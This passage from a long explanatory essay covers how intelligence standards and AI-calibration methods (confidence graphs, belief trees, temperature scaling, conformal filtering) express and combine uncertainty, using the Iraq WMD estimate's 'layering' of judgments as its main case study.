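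The British rule on assumptions is a little weaker. Under PHIA's common analytical standards, analysts "may" state when an assumption is the linchpin of a judgment.

### What a confidence level measures

In practice, "moderate confidence" can mean several things. According to a National Intelligence University (NIU) paper that uses information up to April 2019 and became public in 2024, ICD 203 did not define confidence levels, so agencies wrote their own criteria. All of them gave the most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number and kind of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most products seemed to default to "moderate", which gives readers very little information.

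The paper also points out that the same facts affect both ratings. Poor sources should lower confidence, and they should usually also make the likelihood less extreme. In an invented example, an analyst says with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. NIU calls that combination nonsensical, because such a weak basis can't justify "almost certainly".

The British definition handles this better. PHIA defines confidence as the soundness and stability of the foundations of a likelihood judgment. Analysts use a common tool to assess the information, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They then write down where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. For the bridge, "low confidence, because everything depends on one untested sensor" is much more useful than "low confidence" alone.

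Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, proposes redefining confidence as a measure of how thoroughly the analysts worked. Levin, who has 30 years of experience in intelligence, suggests scoring six factors from 0 to 4, including the time available, the diversity of the team and the search for alternatives. These would be easier to check than an analyst's feeling of confidence. But a team can work thoroughly and still have only one bad source, so a reader would need to know about both the work and the sources.

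None of this shows that confidence levels track anything consistently. NIU concluded that, after years of revised guidance, the agencies had not shown that the levels accurately reflect the uncertainty of their judgments. It set out four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing.

### Grading a source and its information

Analysts also rate individual reports from human sources, often with a two-part code that NATO uses. A letter from A (fully reliable) to E rates the source, and a number from 1 (fully credible) to 5 rates the information. F means that the source's reliability "cannot be judged", and 6 means the same for the information's truth. A C3 report comes from a fairly reliable source and may be true. An F3 report may also be true, but its source's reliability cannot be judged.

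Separating the two makes sense, because a reliable source can pass on a rumor and an unreliable one can be right. But the code has no probabilities attached, so readers have to supply their own. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 people how likely a claim was to be accurate given its rating. Their answers averaged 83% for A1, 59% for C3 and 44% for F3. In an earlier unpublished survey by Mandel and Dhami, 82 intelligence experts gave 93%, 61% and 53%.

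The F3 answers show what can go wrong. If there are only two possibilities and an informant is right 44% of the time, their claim is slight evidence for the opposite. A rating of "cannot be judged" probably wasn't meant to imply this.

The code also rates each report separately. Two informants can each deserve a B2 even if both heard the story from the same person. Readers can't see this shared source from the ratings, so someone has to record separately where each informant got the information.

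### How a truck became 500 tons of chemical weapons

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programs that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." The search after the invasion did not find them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

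The committee called one of the faults "layering". Analysts built new judgments mainly on earlier judgments, with little new information, and did not carry the earlier uncertainty forward. The clearest example is the chain of reasoning about chemical weapons:

1. In spring 2002, a tanker truck stood in a small, secured ammunition store at the al Musayyib barracks. Iraq's chemical weapons program had used this kind of vehicle for decontamination before 1991, so it might be a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
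2. Cargo trucks were coming and going at the barracks. Given the tanker, they might be moving chemical munitions.
3. If Iraq was moving chemical munitions, it must have made the agents to fill them. The estimate therefore said that Iraq had begun producing mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX again.
4. If Iraq had made new agents, its stockpile must have grown. Earlier assessments had put it at 100 tons or less. The new estimate said at least 100 tons and possibly 500, "much of it added in the last year".

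The first step was already weak. An analyst at the State Department told the committee's staff that the vehicle had several uses and could have been a firefighting water truck, which an ordinary ammunition store also needs. Analysts judged that most munitions movements at other Iraqi sites that spring and summer were conventional. The committee received no other intelligence from before the estimate confirming that movements at any of the suspect sites involved chemical weapons.

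To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one munitions movement in ten was chemical, and that a truck of this kind was present at 80% of chemical movements and 40% of conventional ones. Seeing the truck would then raise the probability that a movement was chemical from 10% to 18%. On these figures, the sighting is evidence of chemical weapons, but it is much too weak to support three more judgments.

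The third step also had a gap that was visible at the time. The agencies already believed that Iraq had kept some filled chemical munitions from before 1991, so even if the trucks were carrying chemical munitions, these could have been old ones rather than new production. In a report published the month before the joint estimate, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, took the 2002 movements as a sign that Iraq was distributing chemical munitions before an expected US attack. It also wrote that there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing chemical weapons.

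Seven intelligence reports said that production had resumed, but analysts did not consider them highly reliable. The analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they had relied largely on the activity at al Musayyib instead. They named the four agents because Iraq had made them before and, they thought, still could.

The belief that Iraq still had old weapons was better supported. Iraq couldn't account for more than 1,500 tons of the chemicals used to make such weapons, or for over 550 shells filled with mustard agent. The committee thought analysts could reasonably conclude from this that Iraq might have kept some. It objected to the statement that Iraq "has" them, and to the claims about new production.

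The estimate's opening summary left out most of the doubt. A 2000 assessment had said "we believe" that Iraq had chemical agents, but the summary dropped those words. A footnote in the main text explained how analysts had arrived at 500 tons, but the summary didn't refer to it. A box of confidence levels listed Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under "high confidence" and listed no judgment about its chemical weapons under "moderate" or "low".

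The unclassified version that the government published expressed even less doubt. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the public version bluntly stated as fact conclusions that the secret estimate had qualified.

### The assumption nobody checked

All these steps rested on an assumption that Iraq had active weapons programs. Collectors were told to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but not whether there were any. Analysts and collectors assumed that sources who denied the programs were lying or ill-informed. When clear evidence failed to appear, analysts attributed this to Iraq's skill at hiding things, so the absence of evidence could never count against the assumption.

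No agency dissented from the chemical weapons section. The agencies were interpreting the same activity with the same expectations, so their agreement did not amount to several separate confirmations, though it looks that way to a reader. An error in their shared assumption could affect all their judgments, much as the faulty gauge affected all three claims about the bridge. The agreement also hid some doubts. The State Department's analyst thought the 500-ton figure had been calculated "very poorly" but did not object formally because "up to 500" seemed possible.

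The agencies relied mainly on reports of mobile production vans for their judgment that Iraq's whole biological weapons program was active and growing. Most of those reports came from one informant, code-named Curve Ball, to whom US intelligence had no direct access.

Analysts did handle such reasoning properly in one part of the estimate. They judged that Iraq might still have up to a few dozen Scud missiles, which they also inferred from gaps in Iraq's records. This time they wrote that they had "no direct evidence" and explained where the figure came from. The Senate Intelligence Committee considered that judgment reasonable. It did not ask analysts to stop inferring one thing from another, which is a normal part of analysis.

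### Why fixed words do not prevent layering

Congress responded with a law in 2004 that led to the first version of ICD 203 in 2007. The directive's current rules would have exposed much of what went wrong, because an analyst would have had to write "we judge" instead of "has", state the assumption about the truck, and discuss other reasons it might have been there.

The standard has no rule for combining likelihoods. It requires coherent reasoning and, for a product with several judgments, a main message "drawn collectively from those judgments", but ODNI doesn't explain how to draw that message. An author can use "likely" correctly for each of three claims, then use it again for a conclusion that needs all three, even if all three are unlikely to be true together.

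The scale itself shows why this is a mistake. If "likely" means 55% to 80%, three independent claims that are each "likely" are all true with a probability between 0.55³ and 0.8³, or about 17% to 51%. In the standard's own vocabulary, the combined claim could be anything from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance". It can't be "likely". The effect grows with the number of claims:

| Independent claims that must all hold | Each "likely" | Each "very likely" | Each "almost certain" |
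|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30–64% | 64–90% | 90–98% |
| 3 | 17–51% | 51–86% | 86–97% |
| 5 | 5–33% | 33–77% | 77–95% |
| 10 | 0.3–11% | 11–60% | 60–90% |

If nobody knows how the three "likely" claims depend on each other, the Fréchet bounds allow the conclusion's probability to be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Strong positive dependence could still make the conclusion "likely", but someone would have to argue for that dependence.

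Layering can happen even when every analyst is careful. Suppose one analyst judges at 70% that the trucks carried chemical munitions. A second accepts this and judges at 70% that production has resumed. A third accepts both and judges at 70% that the stockpile has grown. Each writes "likely", and each is right about the step they were asked to judge. The probability that the whole chain holds is 34%, which is "unlikely". The third analyst's 70% is conditional on the first two steps, but the word "likely" in a summary doesn't mention any condition. (The stockpile might also have grown for some reason outside the chain, so 34% is a minimum for that conclusion.)

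Readers add errors when they interpret probability terms. Participants in Karvetski and Mandel's experiment took "highly likely" to mean 77% on average, below the 80% to 90% that British analysts intend. They hadn't seen the British scale, but a busy minister who has seen it may not remember it.

Many analysts would object to calculations in this kind of work. Levin argues that quantified probability works badly for a single decision by a single leader, where there is little past data, and says very few analysts use Bayesian methods. Most rely on expert opinion, which is quick but leaves no record of why someone chose "likely" over "very likely". Levin suggests mapping the argument to decide how certain a judgment should be.

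A map would show the layers of judgment, but it would still need a rule for what happens when one uncertain claim rests on another. The objection to false precision doesn't justify omitting that rule, because multiplying the ends of two ranges requires no data and no more precision than the probability words already imply. At a minimum, an author can keep the condition in the sentence, such as "If the trucks carried chemical munitions, Iraq has probably resumed production," so that the reader knows to look for another judgment about the trucks.

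### Checking assumptions and competing explanations

One exercise meant to catch such problems before publication is the key assumptions check, in which analysts list everything that must be true for a judgment to stand. For each item, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false, and how the judgment would change if it were. For the Iraq chain, the list would include "this type of truck is rarely present without chemical weapons" and "any chemical munitions on the move are newly made". The agencies had similar formal methods, such as assigning teams to argue the opposite case, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign that anyone had used them on the basic assumption.

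A check like this works as a search for defeaters and has the same weakness. People list only the assumptions they notice, and the most dangerous ones can seem too obvious to write down.

Richards Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) at the CIA to make analysts take other explanations seriously. The analyst puts the possible explanations in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, rates the quality and relevance of each piece of evidence, and marks how consistent it is with each explanation. In the usual software, only inconsistent evidence adds points against an explanation. The explanation with the fewest points ranks first, on the principle that evidence can disprove an explanation but can't prove one.

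Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with cases about graffiti. In one, the suspect is either a gang member or a street artist. A background check indicates that the suspect is "likely" a street artist. An informant rated F3 agrees, but another, rated A1, says the suspect is a gang member. In a sample answer, "gang member" gets 2.5 points against it and "street artist" gets 4, so ACH favors "gang member". Bayes' rule gives the same ranking if the background check is right with probability 0.75, the F3 informant with 0.55, and the A1 informant with 0.95. It also gives an 84% probability that the suspect is a gang member, while ACH doesn't give a probability.

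Adding up the points treats each row as separate evidence. The F3 informant contributes half a point. Three more reports that only repeated what the informant said would add no new evidence, but if the analyst gave each its own row, the two scores would be equal. A fourth would put "street artist" ahead.

In another experiment from 2020, which Karvetski and Mandel summarize, ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

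The graffiti experiment assigned 227 Canadian graduates from an online panel to use ACH or no particular method. Each person judged six cases. They had first given their own probabilities for the words and ratings, so the researchers could work out what each person should conclude by their own lights. ACH gave no advantage on any test of coherence:

- Across both groups, people picked the explanation to which they had given the higher probability only 74% of the time, with no clear difference between the groups.
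- The probabilities of the two explanations should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to between 113% and 121%, depending on the strength of the evidence.
- When the same evidence appeared in a mirrored case, ACH users' answers changed by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the others. This difference was on the edge of statistical significance.
- Both groups were too cautious. Their adjusted answers were 13 points away from 50% on average, while their own inputs implied 33.

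ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A report with a 50% chance of being right shouldn't favor either explanation, but it moved their scores about a third as much as a report that was certain to be right.

Earlier studies had similar results. In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that working analysts who used ACH were less coherent and marginally less accurate than analysts who didn't. A later analysis of the same experiment found that the ACH users also relied less on background rates. Much of this research comes from a small group of researchers, but a separate 2019 study by Whitesmith also found that ACH didn't reduce the tendency to favor a preferred explanation.

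ACH's defenders can reasonably reply that the graffiti experiment couldn't test whether the method helps analysts think of an explanation they would have missed, which is what the Iraq analysts needed. Participants were given both explanations and all the evidence, and were told that the items were independent. A table with a column for "ordinary munitions and a fire truck" might have been useful even with bad arithmetic. The results are a good reason not to use ACH scores to set confidence, but they are weaker evidence against drawing the table.

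### Whether reviewers apply the standard consistently

A standard for good analysis only helps if reviewers can recognize analysis that fails it. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested this by having students score reports on invented intelligence problems, using a simplified version of the form that ODNI's reviewers use. The eight criteria included how well the writers described their sources and explained uncertainty. IARPA funded both this research and BARD.

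In the first experiment, 41 students worked without training. Agreement between them was 0.29, where 1 is perfect, and their scores correlated only weakly (0.29) with those of experts on the problems. In the second, 36 other students first spent up to 45 minutes scoring a practice report in small groups. Their agreement was 0.61, and so was the correlation with the experts' scores.

Training probably helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The second experiment used the 13 reports on which the first group had agreed least, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat even without training. Students who had practiced together also scored the same report, and they may have learned their group's interpretation of the criteria rather than one shared across groups. Plausible values for the 0.61 figure range from below zero to 0.89.

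Agreement improved on whether reports explained uncertainty and considered alternatives, but not on the description of sources or the quality of the logic, the criteria most relevant to layering. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that nobody should review a report alone. Real reviewers have more training than these students, and at ODNI two of them score each report independently before discussing it, so they may do better.

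Consistent reviewing also doesn't guarantee accurate analysis. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) studied assessments that analysts wrote during training in the Dutch armed forces. More rigorous assessments were more often right. The link between rigor and the precision of the stated probabilities was weaker than expected, so following the standards seems to improve the judgment more than the probability assigned to it.

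Some scholars doubt that better standards would have changed much in 2002. Marcoci and colleagues cite several who blame policymakers more than analysts. When an official raised doubts about Curve Ball, a CIA manager replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curve Ball had said. No combination rule can stop policymakers from disregarding the analysis, but a summary containing the word "unlikely" would have been harder to quote in favor of war.

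### Standards written for human analysts

ICD 203 and the British guidance on uncertainty don't mention AI, so an AI-drafted assessment that an agency publishes has to meet the same requirements as any other. The false report about a Chinese ship, which reached US military planners in 2026, shows why someone needs to check that AI-drafted assessments meet those requirements.

Some of the requirements suit an AI draft well because a reviewer can check them regardless of who wrote it. The reviewer can open the cited reports, see whether they support the text, and ask what happens if a stated assumption is false. Confidence levels are harder to apply to AI drafts. ODNI bases them partly on the analyst's understanding of the topic, and an agency can't judge a model's understanding from a fluent paragraph. Levin's version would be easier to verify because software can record which sources a model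 opened and which alternatives it examined.

Layering is a particular risk when a model works from an agency's archive, which holds both raw reports and earlier assessments. The model can cite an assessment that something was probably true as a source for stating it as fact. An agency could require every judgment in a draft to link to the original reports beneath it, and to label any link that leads only to another judgment. In the Iraq estimate, the links from the "500 tons" figure would have led through three other judgments to evidence about one truck.

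## Calibration against outcomes: treat the AI's confidence as a raw score

A reviewer who traces a number back to the original reports learns where it came from, but not whether numbers like it tend to be right. That requires comparing earlier numbers with what actually happened. If 60% of the conclusions an AI marks 0.9 turn out to be true, a reader should treat its next 0.9 as 0.6, whatever the AI meant by the number.

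People who favor this approach think a combination rule should be trusted only if its results match known outcomes. Every rule relies on facts about dependence that nobody can observe directly, so a rule can look reasonable and still give bad answers. Comparing the final number with outcomes tests the inputs, the assumptions about dependence and the rule together. Graydon and Holloway wanted this kind of evidence for assurance cases, but safety engineers write few cases and most of their systems never fail. The evidence is easier to collect for an AI agent, which can attempt thousands of tasks whose results a program can check.

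### Split the task, score the parts, multiply

The Confidence Reasoning Graphs of King and colleagues estimate whether an AI agent did what its user asked, using only the record of a single run. The method has four steps:

1. A language model starts with the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims that must all hold. For a bug fix, these might be that the bug is gone and that the agent introduced no new ones. The model also restates general claims in terms of the specific task, such as "the loop now processes every item exactly once".
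2. The model goes through the record for evidence and labels each item as supporting a claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. If the agent gave up on running the project's tests, for instance, that leaves a claim unverified.
3. In a separate call for each of the smallest claims, a model reads the evidence and a shortened record, then gives the probability that the claim is true.
4. The program multiplies these probabilities.

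In one run, an agent had to enroll an employee in health insurance, which involved creating a case, linking a survey and notifying the employee. The claims about these steps scored between 0.93 and 0.96. Multiplying those scores gave 0.71 for the main objective, and including claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the total to 0.58, even though the agent had succeeded.

In another successful run, the total was only 0.08. The agent had first entered a status that the system didn't allow, so the claim about following policy scored 0.10. The agent then corrected the mistake, but the model hadn't listed the correction as evidence. A user who saw only the total would probably reject the work, but with the graph they could find the low score, check that step and overrule the score.

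### Results on three benchmarks

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by agents using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work such as handling personnel cases and email) and SkillsBench (tasks that would take a person at least an hour). Each benchmark has its own program that checks whether a run succeeded.

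Two other models, Qwen-3.8 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol, estimated the confidence. For comparison, each also read the full record and gave a single overall confidence estimate. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and success rate after sorting the runs by confidence into ten roughly equal groups. Discrimination is how often a successful run gets a higher confidence estimate than a failed one, so guessing would give 50%.

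| Benchmark and success rate | Estimating model | Calibration error, one number | Calibration error, graph | Discrimination, one number | Discrimination, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, 73% | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18 | 0.09 | 66% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, 73% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.16 | 57% | 62% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, 39% | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.49 | 0.13 | 60% | 62% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, 39% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.24 | 50% | 67% |
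| SkillsBench, 49% | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.41 | 0.11 | 65% | 65% |
| SkillsBench, 49% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.22 | 54% | 65% |

The graphs improved calibration in every row and cost 4 to 7 cents per run with Qwen. They also improved it for two other agents on SWE-Bench Verified, reducing the error from 0.19 to 0.05 for OpenAI's Codex and from 0.19 to 0.11 for Anthropic's Claude Code.

Better calibration can also lead to better decisions. King and colleagues scored each confidence estimate by the results users would get if they accepted the agent's work whenever the confidence met their threshold. Accepting good work earned a point, accepting bad work lost more points for more cautious users, and rejecting everything scored zero. On the office tasks, Qwen's single confidence number earned an average score of −0.57, so users would have done better to reject every run. With the graph, the average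 score was 0.08.

Discrimination improved less consistently. It fell from 66% to 57% with Qwen on SWE-Bench Verified, and from 64% to 54%, which is close to guessing, on the Claude Code runs. In both cases, a user trying to pick out the failed runs would have done better with the single number, despite its worse calibration.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), reflects both qualities. With Qwen, the graphs scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three benchmarks, where lower is better. Always giving the agents' overall success rate as the confidence would have scored about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. The graphs came close to the right success rate without having it as an input, which is useful when there is no record of past runs. But they added little information about which runs had succeeded.

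### Which part of the method helps

King and colleagues also compared versions of the method on a separate set of development tasks. When the prompt described how to break down the task and asked for one number, the calibration error was 0.38. Showing the model a finished graph and asking for one number reduced the error only to 0.35. Scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores reduced it to 0.10.

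It might seem from this that asking about one claim at a time makes a model more careful. But they also tried several combination rules on identical graphs with identical claim scores, on office tasks and on SWE-Smith, a set of artificial software problems:

| Rule | Calibration error, office tasks | Discrimination, office tasks | Calibration error, SWE-Smith | Discrimination, SWE-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
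| Product | 0.13 | 67% | 0.11 | 55% |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 | 64% | 0.14 | 55% |
| Belief tree with learned error rates | 0.25 | 66% | 0.07 | 57% |
| Upper Fréchet bound (minimum) | 0.28 | 72% | 0.20 | 56% |
| Geometric mean of all claims | 0.45 | 72% | 0.25 | 57% |
| Average | 0.51 | 71% | 0.25 | 57% |
| Maximum | 0.59 | 51% | 0.29 | 54% |

Averaging the separate scores gave an error of 0.51 on the office tasks, so most of the improvement came from multiplying the scores, not from scoring separately. This makes sense for tasks where every requirement has to be met, because in an average, nine finished steps can make up for one that failed. The minimum, which GRADE uses for linked evidence, ranked the office runs better than the product did but gave scores that were too high.

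The belief tree had a lower error than the product on SWE-Smith. King and colleagues had also used the development tasks while writing their prompts, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main test.

### Why multiplying might work for the wrong reason

The product of the claim scores would be right if the scores were accurate and the claims were independent, but it could also be right because two errors cancel out. Language models often give confidences that are too high, and multiplying the scores of positively dependent claims makes the result too low, so multiplication may partly offset the overconfidence. This is an inference that King and colleagues did not show. Their benchmarks record whether each task succeeded, but not whether each smaller claim was true.

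Suppose a model gives each of five claims a score of 0.9, so the product is 0.59. In one set of tasks, the claims are independent and each is true 90% of the time. In another, a single misunderstanding makes all five claims false in 41% of runs, and all five are true in the rest. In both sets, all five claims are true in 59% of runs, so the product looks calibrated. But in the second set, each claim is true only 59% of the time, so the individual scores are much too high. If the developer corrected each score to 0.59, the product would fall to 0.07.

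GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Three AI judges rated its graphs more logically sound than Qwen's, but the graphs were less well calibrated. On the office tasks, their mean confidence was 0.15, although about 39% of the runs succeeded. Qwen's mean confidence on the same tasks was 0.39, almost exactly right. The judges also found more overlap between GPT-5.6 Sol's claims, so multiplying their confidences would count the same doubt several times.

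Even where the two errors cancel out, an extra claim can easily upset the balance, because every score below 1 lowers the product. A good calibration record is therefore evidence about only one combination of model, prompt and type of task, and changing any of them calls for a new test.

### Belief trees: learn how often a score misleads

An analyst can also treat an AI's confidence like the bridge sensor's reading, as evidence from an instrument with known error rates. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured these rates in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, using statements that people had already labeled true or false. The model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 65% of the true statements, but also to 32% of the false ones. If a statement is as likely to be true as false beforehand, a score in that range, such as 0.95, means the probability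 that it is true is only 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.32), or 67%.

To improve on this, the method builds a tree of related statements. A language model splits the original statement into parts, writes new ones that would support or contradict it, or suggests corrected versions. Another model works out how most of these relate logically to the original. The tree is a small Bayesian network in which the truth of each statement is hidden and only the model's scores are visible.

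One of their examples is the true statement that a star's temperature depends on its mass and energy, which the model scores at only 0.1. By the measured error rates, 12% of true statements and 30% of false ones score that low, so the probability that it is true is 29%. Suppose the model gives a high score to a second statement that follows from the first, and a low score to a third that contradicts it. Under the method's assumptions, these scores are 1.34 and 1.43 times as probable if the first statement is true as if it is false. Together they raise its probability from 29% to 43%. Another statement like the second would raise it to just over 50%.

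With GPT-3.5, this raised discrimination from 76% using the model's score alone to 79% on each of two sets of mainly scientific statements. A rival method that compares repeated answers did better on a set of biographies. Hou and colleagues treat supporting and contradicting statements as independent once the truth of the original is known. That is doubtful when one model writes and scores them all, because a single misconception could affect several scores.

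The learned error rates also have to suit the task. In King and colleagues' comparison, the belief tree's calibration error was 0.07 on the SWE-Smith software problems, the lowest of any method, but 0.25 on the office tasks. Someone who had tested it only on the software problems would have trusted it too much on the office tasks.

### Temperature scaling: shrink the scores

A simpler correction leaves the claims alone and adjusts the final score. Temperature scaling first converts a confidence c to its log-odds, log(c ÷ (1 − c)), which is zero at 0.5 and grows as c approaches 1. It divides this by a number T and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 3, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73, 0.8 becomes 0.61 and 0.5 stays the same. The user chooses the T that best fits a set of cases with known outcomes. (This T is not the temperature setting that controls randomness.)

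If the user fits T to whole conclusions, they don't have to estimate how the claims depend on each other, because the outcomes already reflect that dependence. They would still have to estimate it if they corrected each claim separately.

King and colleagues fitted a T for each method on their development tasks. On the office tasks, this reduced the error of Qwen's single number from 0.49 to 0.16, almost as low as the graph's unscaled error of 0.13. Much of the graph's advantage therefore came from correcting overconfidence, which can also be done with a record of outcomes. Scaling the graph's scores reduced its error to 0.07.

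A single number T can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't turn a 0.8 into a 0.4, even if the outcomes support 0.4. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant to the log-odds. Neither method normally changes how the claims rank. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to 22 combinations of model and task, and the ranking stayed the same in all of them.

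*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case. A model answering medical exam questions was so overconfident that the best T was about 47.9. Scaling narrowed the range of its scores from 0.5–1 to about 0.50–0.62. The new scores matched the model's accuracy more closely, but were no better for deciding which answers to trust.

A fitted T can also increase the error on new data. For King and colleagues' graphs on SWE-Bench Verified, scaling raised the error from 0.09 to 0.13, probably because the development set contained artificial software problems instead of real ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) fitted a T on clear images, where it reduced the error from 0.090 to 0.002, but the same T raised the error on very dark images from 0.650 to 0.756.

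### Conformal methods: keep only claims that pass a tested threshold

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee instead of a corrected probability. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it in 2024 to filter the claims in a language model's answer. Suppose the bridge owner has 99 earlier AI-drafted reports, and inspectors have checked every claim in them:

1. For each report, the owner finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it was true.
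2. The owner sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the 90th.
3. In a new report, the owner keeps only the claims that score above this threshold.

The probability that all the claims kept in the new report are true is then at least 90%. If the new report is the same kind of case as the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th is at least 90%.

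More generally, with n earlier cases and an accepted error rate of α, the owner sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The claims can depend on each other in any way, and the scores don't have to be probabilities.

This filter can leave gaps in an argument. It might drop the claim about the sensor readings but keep the growth rate calculated from them. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) fixed this by having GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. The method removes claims with high risk scores, then removes any claim that depends on a removed one. What remains has to be both true and properly supported. The 90% guarantee holds even if the graph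 is wrong, as long as people judge the calibration answers directly. However, a bad graph can make the filter remove too much.

On competition math problems, the method reached 90% correctness while keeping close to 80% of the claims. But only 64% of the error-free answers still contained a correct final answer, and the rest had sound steps without the right conclusion. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for long answers, and its graphs for biographies made no sense because biographical facts don't follow from one another.

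In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply the threshold while the AI is still building its argument. Each new claim raises a combined risk score, and the argument stops before the score crosses the limit. They note that no general principle exists for combining the uncertainties of linked claims, so they trained a small model to do it and compared it with simple rules. With a 95% target, the small model kept 14% to 22% of the claims, depending on the dataset. Adding up the claims' uncertainties, much as the lower Fréchet bound does, kept at most 4% and sometimes none.

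In principle, the guarantee from conformal calibration holds for any combination rule whose score can only rise as claims are added. A bad rule just makes the filter remove more useful claims. But a filter that removes everything also meets its target, because an empty report contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often produced answers with little or no content. They also found that small models that check whether a source supports a claim gave scores at least as useful as a language model's confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

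High targets also need a lot of data. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine earlier cases, a 99% guarantee needs 99, and a 99.95% guarantee needs 1,999. With fewer cases, the only way to meet the target is to keep nothing. Barrett and colleagues' full safety case would need 99.95% confidence in each of its 100 components, and nobody has records of 1,999 comparable attacks.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

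All these methods assume that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration, and fairly small differences can break that assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested the effect of changing eight models' settings after calibration. When the settings stayed the same, the set of answers the method kept included the right one 90.2% of the time, close to the intended rate. When the settings changed, that figure fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst cases.

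Calibration can also fail when people change how they question a model. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models on neutral questions and then put social pressure on them to agree with a given answer. The coverage guarantee failed for most of the models. Recalibrating on questions with the same pressure restored 90.0% coverage, but that requires knowing what has changed and having labeled examples of it. An analyst who tells an AI which conclusion the boss expects may not notice that they have changed the conditions.

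A guarantee that holds on average can still fail for a whole group of cases. If 90% of the bridge owner's reports concern routine wear and 10% concern cracks, the filter could work for every report on wear, fail for every report on cracks, and still be right 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in agents that took up to 50 steps, where overconfidence appeared only at later stages and was not visible when they pooled all stages of a run. The usual remedy is to check each group separately, but this leaves fewer outcomes per group. With only 20 outcomes, a source that is right 90% of the time still has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right.

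### Judgments that happen once

Many important analyses have no suitable record. In 2002, the intelligence agencies had no set of comparable cases from which to estimate how often a judgment like the one on Iraq's weapons was right. The bridge owner might never learn whether the report was correct, because closing a lane could keep the bridge within its limit. For such judgments, nobody can show that the new case is exchangeable with earlier ones, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. The owner could still use a correction fitted on software tasks, but would have to assume that the AI makes similar mistakes about bridges.

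Many of the smaller claims can be checked even if the conclusion can't. An inspector can measure the crack again, and an analyst can check whether a cited document contains the quoted figure. A record of such checks can show, for example, that claims the AI rates at 0.9 are right only 60% of the time. But claims that are easy to check are probably also easier to get right, so the AI may do worse on the rest. The owner would also still need a rule for combining the corrected confidences, and would have no outcomes to test it on.

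Without outcomes, an owner can at least test whether the AI's probabilities are consistent with each other. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test based on the chain rule. The owner asks, in separate conversations, for the probability that the sensor readings are right, the probability that the growth rate is right if the readings are, and the probability that both are right. If the first two answers are 0.9 and 0.89, the third should be their product, 0.80. If it is 0.9 instead, at least one of the three answers is wrong. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the answers are right, because a model that always answered 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 would pass for every bridge.

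## Whether confidence levels written by an AI can be used as inputs

A combination rule only turns some numbers into another number, so the result can't mean more than the numbers an AI supplied. The five approaches would lose different things if those numbers turned out to be poor:

| Approach | What it takes from the AI | What it would give up if the numbers are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian networks | A probability for every entry in the tables | The computed probabilities. The graph would still show which claims share a source. |
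| Assurance cases with numbers | Confidence in each claim and sideclaim | The confidence in the top claim. The written argument and its defeaters would remain. |
| Evidence grading | Judgments about studies, but no probabilities | Nothing, though a grade never gave a probability in the first place |
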